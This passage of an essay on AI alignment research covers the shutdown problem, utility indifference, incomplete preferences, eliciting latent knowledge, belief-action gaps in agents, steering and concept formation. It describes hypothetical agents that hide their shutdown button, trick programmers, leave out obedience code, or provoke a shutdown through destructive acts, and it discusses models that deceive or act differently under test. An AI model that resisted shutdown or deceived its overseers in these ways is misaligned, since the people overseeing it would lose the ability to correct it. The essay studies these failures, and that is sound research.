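|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent behaves well only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as carrying on. Nobody can fix the value of shutting down in advance, because the value of carrying on can change. If the agent had good luck and its normal job became worth 30, the agent would again try to avoid a shutdown worth 10.

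Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong introduced, adjusts the number automatically. For each action a that the agent might take first, the function adds a correction f to the score for shutting down:

f(a) = (expected value of the normal job if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses, given a)

When we add f to the shutdown score, its second term cancels that score on average, leaving its first term. Each action is then worth what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button, whether or not somebody does. Leaving the button alone is worth 10, and hiding it or tricking the programmers is worth 9. If someone does press the button, the agent shuts down, because f depends only on its earlier action and doesn't affect which final action scores best.

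Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any utility merely to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. But it also won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown working. Suppose the agent is building heavy machinery and would gain 0.01 utility by leaving out the code that makes the machines obey the button. It would leave the code out even if the shutdown score included an enormous penalty for machines that keep going.

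| | Normal job | Shutdown score | Correction | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines ignore it | 10.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010.01 | 10.01 |

The correction repays the whole penalty, so the agent leaves out the code.

The agent may also want the button pressed at particular times. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility of the normal job, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. More seriously, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do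 something destructive after a disappointment so that the programmers would press it.

Utility indifference therefore makes the agent shut down on command, as wanted, but somewhat distorts its normal behaviour. It removes the simplest reasons for hiding the button or tricking the programmers, but not every reason, and it doesn't make the agent build obedient machines. It also doesn't make the agent suspect that it might need correction, which is what Yudkowsky's problem is about. The agent instead chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machines the agent builds, but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

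### Giving up the complete ranking

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet a few conditions that seem reasonable will sometimes give something up to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, and that more patient agents will give up more. He thinks the most promising condition to drop is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. He proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it shuts down at the same time. The agent also refuses any action that is worse than another for every possible time of shutdown.

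| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Hide it | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.4 |

An ordinary expected utility maximiser hides the button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because hiding it lowers the payoff by 1 in both columns and the agent doesn't count a later shutdown as a benefit. Thornley and several colleagues have since trained simple agents in small grid worlds. These agents collect coins effectively while choosing more or less at random between shorter and longer runs.

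This is an advance on the shutdown problem, since it removes the motive to delay shutdown without calculating a reward to offset it. But it doesn't give the agent a motive to repair a broken button, and the rule in the table doesn't forbid the arm that presses the button on tails, because the arm makes the late shutdowns better and the early ones worse. The proposal also depends on the agent keeping the gaps in its preferences as it learns, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument about trading taste against health gives a reason why some agents would fill them.

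Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to remove the conflict between correction and the agent's other aims. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposed training an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible, so that it would have no other goal for a shutdown to interrupt. But its designers would need to be able to tell whether it had learned corrigibility. Yudkowsky doubts that testing could establish this, because an agent that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might apply the same principle differently once it could think about it more deeply.

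## What design methods assume and what they would need

If testing can't show whether an agent has learned a goal, its designers could instead write the goal into a part of the program that they can read and change. Programmers have built agents this way since the 1980s.

### Building the states in

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data. Its design comes from Michael Bratman's account of people as creatures who make plans and stick to them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a delivery robot's sensors detect that the lift is out of order. The program adds this to the robot's beliefs and resolves any conflict with earlier ones. It then generates desires, such as taking a parcel to the fourth floor and recharging the battery. Desires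 can conflict, so a filter selects a consistent and achievable set, which becomes the robot's intentions. For each intention the program chooses a plan, usually a sequence of actions that a programmer wrote in advance.

An engineer can delete the robot's desire to recharge without touching any other entry, but an entry's name doesn't guarantee its effects. A robot with a desire called "deliver parcel" will leave parcels in the car park if the plan for that desire is written that way. To check that the entries have the effects you would expect from their names, the engineer has to change them one at a time, under many combinations of beliefs, and see what the robot does. She can do this for a robot with a few dozen handwritten plans, but such a robot can't do much that its programmers didn't foresee.

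Programmers can make the robot more capable by replacing some of the handwritten parts with learned ones. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on this approach in BDI agents and agents with a similar structure. In 81 of them, the learned parts represented beliefs, made plans or did both. Only three used learning to filter intentions, and none used it to generate the options for filtering. Where a network learned the agent's desires or intentions, these were mostly implicit in its internal activity, and in some systems one network represented both. Agiollo and Omicini point out that nobody can then validate the agent's intentions. Other systems, like the agent that planned a party in Smallville, keep intentions as readable text for a language model to interpret.

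Planners that learn raise the same problem. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games, starts without the rules of a game, learns a model of it, and plans by trying out moves in this model. One network estimates how good a position is and another suggests promising moves. Having these separate networks doesn't separate MuZero's picture of the world from its aims, because training adjusts all the parts together and the model itself predicts rewards. The model doesn't have to predict what the next screen will look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about value even where it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

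*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. The agents' learned models predicted rewards well for short sequences of actions that the agents were likely to take, but were less accurate the less likely the sequence was. When the agents searched their models without the network that suggests moves, they did much worse on the cart task than a search using the true rules, and they failed completely on the other two tasks.

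MuZero's model therefore can't do everything the grid planner's map can. If an engineer gave MuZero a new goal, good plans would probably include actions the agent had seldom taken, and the model is least accurate about those. He et al. did not change the goal, and they warn that models trained in other ways, such as by predicting observations, may behave differently. An engineer could test for separation directly by giving a trained agent a new reward function, leaving its model unchanged, and checking whether it plans well.

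### Training a reporter

Designers who can't build in a system's beliefs might train a second network to report them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this aim in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of a camera. The system might work out that the diamond is gone, yet correctly predict that the camera will still show a diamond. The second network, called the reporter, would use the system's internal activity to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

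To train the reporter, people need cases where they already know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the system's own belief and a reporter that gives what a person watching the cameras would believe would both be scored as correct every time. Their answers differ only when the system has information that people can't see, which is when people most need the reporter.

Benson-Tilsen's *A Hermeneutic Net for Agency* includes a fictional dialogue between a hopeful designer and a critic. The designer wants an honest AI system that will say what its plans would lead to, so that people can reject the bad ones. The critic answers that if the system isn't aiming at what people want, they will have to reject all its plans, and it will be useless. This assumes that nearly all the plans of a powerful system with the wrong aim are bad, but the critic gives little argument for that. A system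 with a slightly wrong aim might still produce many acceptable plans.

The designer then suggests asking the system what it is trying to do, and training a reporter to find where the system stores each piece of information. The critic accepts that this could work for the position of the cheese in a maze, because people can check the answer. But the critic says it wouldn't extend to ideas people can't evaluate, and a system that does anything very new will have such ideas. The designer hopes honesty is simple enough for the reporter to apply it to new kinds of questions. The critic replies that the reporter would have to understand the system's ideas and work out how to explain them, so the designers would have to align a second intelligent system.

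Even a reporter willing to answer honestly might have trouble doing so if the listener lacks the relevant concept. The critic imagines explaining a grandmaster's chess move to a beginner. The move weakens a pawn chain, a line of pawns that defend one another, but the beginner doesn't know what a pawn chain is. Listing which pieces attack or defend which others amounts to teaching her the concept. She can sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking about results, such as whether she will lose her queen in the next five moves, but only if she already has a concept for the result that worries her.

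The critic's last objection is that deleting whatever the reporter identifies as knowledge about manipulating people may not remove it permanently. If such knowledge helps the system do well in training, it may develop again in a form the reporter doesn't recognise. Designers who read the reports without acting on them don't create this pressure, but they don't make the system any safer either.

According to Benson-Tilsen, honesty seems promising because we imagine the speaker's reports and plans coming from the same view of the world. A separate reporter loses this advantage. Honesty's promise also depends on the system having a single view, so that for each proposition, it always acts as if the proposition were true or always acts as if it were false. Claude did not meet this standard when it called a passage French and kept writing it in Spanish. But Smolin and Wilder could use one number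 to predict much of what capable models said and decided about a case, so some systems may come close.

To test for a single view, researchers need to compare what a system reports with what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model that only converses takes no actions apart from its statements. If it makes two contradictory statements, it isn't obvious which one to treat as its belief.

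An agent that moves around gives better evidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B another grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still tried to move that way. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions for which they had collected reports. At least one of six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six reports stayed correct.

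Adding the reports to other information slightly improved predictions of when the model would abandon a good move. The researchers obtained the reports by asking separate questions, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose. But a designer who read only the reports would have seen no sign of a problem in those 66 cases.

### Adjusting internal directions

Instead of reading a state, engineers can try to push it. The activity at one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose engineers average a model's activity when it is flattering people, and subtract its average activity when it is being blunt. The result is a direction in this space, and they can add some of it while the model is working:

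new activity = old activity + strength × direction

This method, called steering, assumes that a trait or goal corresponds to a direction that controls it in many situations and controls little else. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions for malice, flattery and making things up in two open-weight language models. Subtracting a trait's direction while a model wrote weakened the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. The loss was smaller when the researchers added the unwanted direction during further training and removed it afterwards. Because the direction was already present, training pushed the model's weights less towards the trait.

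A trait such as flattery affects the style of many answers. Steering a model towards one particular choice may be harder. To measure how well this worked in their grid, Okcu and colleagues changed the model's activity at about the last 12 tokens (words or word fragments) of its reasoning. In separate trials, they added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct.

| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
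|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision | 20.8% at the best layer |
| Add the sentence, when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Add the sentence, when that probability was at least 0.95 | 62.5% |

The chosen direction did no better than a random one. Yet the researchers could use the activity at those tokens to predict how settled the model was on one move. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning. They caution that the comparison with a random direction covers only the layers and edits they tried, and that it doesn't show the model ignores the information in that activity.

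Without the random direction as a control, a researcher might have counted every switch as evidence that she had found the state behind the move. To establish that a direction controls a goal, she would have to show that it outperforms random directions in situations she hadn't used to find it, and check that the model's other abilities stayed the same. If the model will keep learning, she would also have to repeat the tests after further training.

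The sentence controlled the model much better than the direction did, and anyone can read it. But it works like an instruction in a prompt, so its influence depends on whatever makes the model rely on what it has just written. Someone else could also add a sentence recommending a different move.

### Training and testing without naming a state

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour without trying to identify any goal inside it. They have people or another model compare pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues object that this can reduce complex values, which depend on culture and context,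 to choices between two options.

This approach avoids having to find a goal inside the model. But designers still need the model to behave well in situations they haven't tested, so they assume that whatever produced its good behaviour will keep producing it. They are therefore assuming something about the inside of the model, though nobody has identified the part responsible.

Testing can support the assumption to a limited extent. If a system fails in a fraction p of situations, its chance of passing n independent tests is

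(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses (p = 0.001) has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (n = 3,000). A designer whose system passes them all can therefore be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people then use it a million times, there could still be almost 1,000 failures. That may be acceptable for a program that corrects spelling, but not for one whose failures do lasting harm. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will face, so it doesn't cover new kinds of situation or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

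Designers who understand how a system works can learn far more from the same number of tests. Nobody can check every input to Benson-Tilsen's list-sorting program, but one kind of sorting program, the sorting network, can be verified without checking every input. A sorting network follows a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two places in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Mathematicians have proved that if a network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, it correctly sorts every list of numbers of that length. So 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests are enough to prove that a network correctly sorts all lists of ten numbers. The same tests would prove very little about an unknown program, which might contain an instruction to misplace the number 7,319. Nobody knows a comparable fact about language models, so developers have to treat them more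 like the unknown program.

### Revising the concepts first

Benson-Tilsen thinks designers need better concepts before they can say what to build, look for or test. Concepts are hard to improve one at a time because each depends on others. Explaining corrigibility, for example, requires saying what it means to try to do something, to have a flaw and to be an agent, and each of these ideas is also unclear. Someone who stops to clarify all of them never gets back to corrigibility.

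He proposes analysing all the relevant concepts together, a method he calls a hermeneutic net, after the study of interpretation. For each concept, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, existing formal definitions and statements that use it, and note where these conflict. They would analyse each concept just well enough to help with related ones, and return to it as their understanding of the others improved.

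One of his examples starts from the statement that a corrigible agent doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. If optimising means steering the world into a small set of possible states, we have to decide whether "the world" includes the agent's own thoughts. It must, because if the operators can read those thoughts, the agent could deceive them by changing how it thinks. The requirement on corrigibility therefore leads to a requirement on the concept of a world, which we wouldn't have noticed by studying that concept alone.

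Benson-Tilsen says the plan is untested and is just the first obvious thing to try. A commenter objected that many of the concepts on his list, such as probability and causal inference, already belong to mature fields, and that researchers should concentrate on unsettled ones such as agency and value. The example supports Benson-Tilsen to some extent, since a good concept from another field may leave out something that matters for the agent being inspected. But he gives no rule for deciding when a revised concept is good enough. One reasonable test would be whether someone with the concept could predict the effect of an edit to a system before making it.

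Mathematicians have tried to say when different minds should arrive at the same concept. John Wentworth and David Lorell define a natural latent, which in the simplest case is a variable that summarises what two observations have in common. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Given the variable, neither observation provides any information about the other.
2. Someone could work out the variable from either observation alone.

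Suppose a factory fills each box with pens of a single colour, and the pens vary at random in other ways. Alice's variable is the colour of the pens in a box. She can learn it from any pen, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one pen by looking at another. Bob's variable is the machine that filled the box. Machines 1 and 2 use red pens, and machine 3 uses blue ones. Bob can always work out the colour from the machine, but if the pens are red, Alice can't work out which machine filled the box.

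This is true of anyone whose variable meets the first condition and who makes the same predictions about the pens as Alice. If Bob's variable left the colour open, one pen would still give him information about the next, so his variable wouldn't meet that condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which is about how an agent organises what it knows, gives a related result. For example, a caretaker might keep notes so that she can describe a road, a garden or both. For either one, she has to say whether it has rained. She also has to say whether there is oil on the surface if she is describing the road, and whether someone has mown the grass if she is describing the garden. The three facts are independent, and each is as likely to be true as false. The table shows how many notes she has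 to read with three ways of organising them.

| Notes | Road | Garden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, oil, mowing | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Oil, mowing, and whether "rain" and "oil" have the same answer | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rain (for the road), rain (for the garden), oil, mowing | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement is as efficient as possible for every request. Another caretaker could write "dry" where this one writes "rain", but if her notes were equally efficient, one of her notes would have to contain the same information. Eisenstat proves, roughly, that when two agents organise their information almost as efficiently as possible for the same questions, the matching parts contain nearly the same information.

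These results could help with the vault. If "where the diamond is" is a natural latent, a system that predicts the same observations as we do, using a variable that meets the first condition, must have the information a reporter needs. But the theorem allows that information to be an arbitrarily complicated function of the system's own variables, and researchers can find almost anything in a network if they allow complicated matchings. Condensation also depends on which questions an agent has to answer, so a system designed for a very different job might organise its information differently. Both theories concern how agents represent the world. A system that wants to protect the diamond could share the concept of a diamond with one that wants to steal it, so designers would still need a way to find out what each one wants.

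### A general theory or one system built to be understood

In 2026 *We are confused about agency* and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how much a designer has to understand. *We are confused about agency* recommends studying particular problems, such as how to build a learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for a system to allow correction reliably (corrigibility). It connects both problems with trust, since readable knowledge would help people trust a system and corrigibility would require the system to trust people.

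The dispute was about a claim in Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay that designing a mind to have specifiable effects is "out of order" before anyone understands how the effects of minds in general are determined. The post's author replied that designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs that they can verify, even though they can't verify every program they are given.

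Both parts of this analogy are correct. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its results have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. But in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They designed its roughly 8,700 lines of C with the proof in mind, and the proof took about 200,000 lines.

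To verify seL4, Klein and colleagues needed a general account of what instructions in C do and a precise specification to check the code against, but they didn't need to understand every program. Nobody has written such a specification for an agent that accepts correction. An agent that learns will also change the part of itself that a proof was about, whereas seL4's code stays the same after its proof.

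Benson-Tilsen concedes that designers may not need to understand all minds, or even most of them, but he thinks they can't design one mind without understanding minds somewhat more generally. He doesn't know how much more. He argues that a mind can change itself, so a designer has to know which of its elements will last. He believes, for instance, that he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly, and that this decision would survive any other changes he chose to make to himself. Even if he is right, that is evidence only that some elements of a mind can last, and a designer still wouldn't know how to build such an element.

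The post agreed that researchers lack the concepts they need to align AI systems, but called it a mistake to study what a mind is when the aim is to understand trust. It also acknowledged that agents built on a sound theory tend to become hard to understand as they run.

The analogy with verified programs is a good argument for starting with one carefully designed system, especially if the system won't change once people start using it. The argument is weaker for a system that keeps learning. Its designers would have to prove that each change the system could make to itself preserves the property they care about, though they wouldn't need a theory of every possible mind. They would also have to state that property in terms that still apply after the system replaces its concepts, as de Blanc's agent did when it found a fifth square in its corridor.
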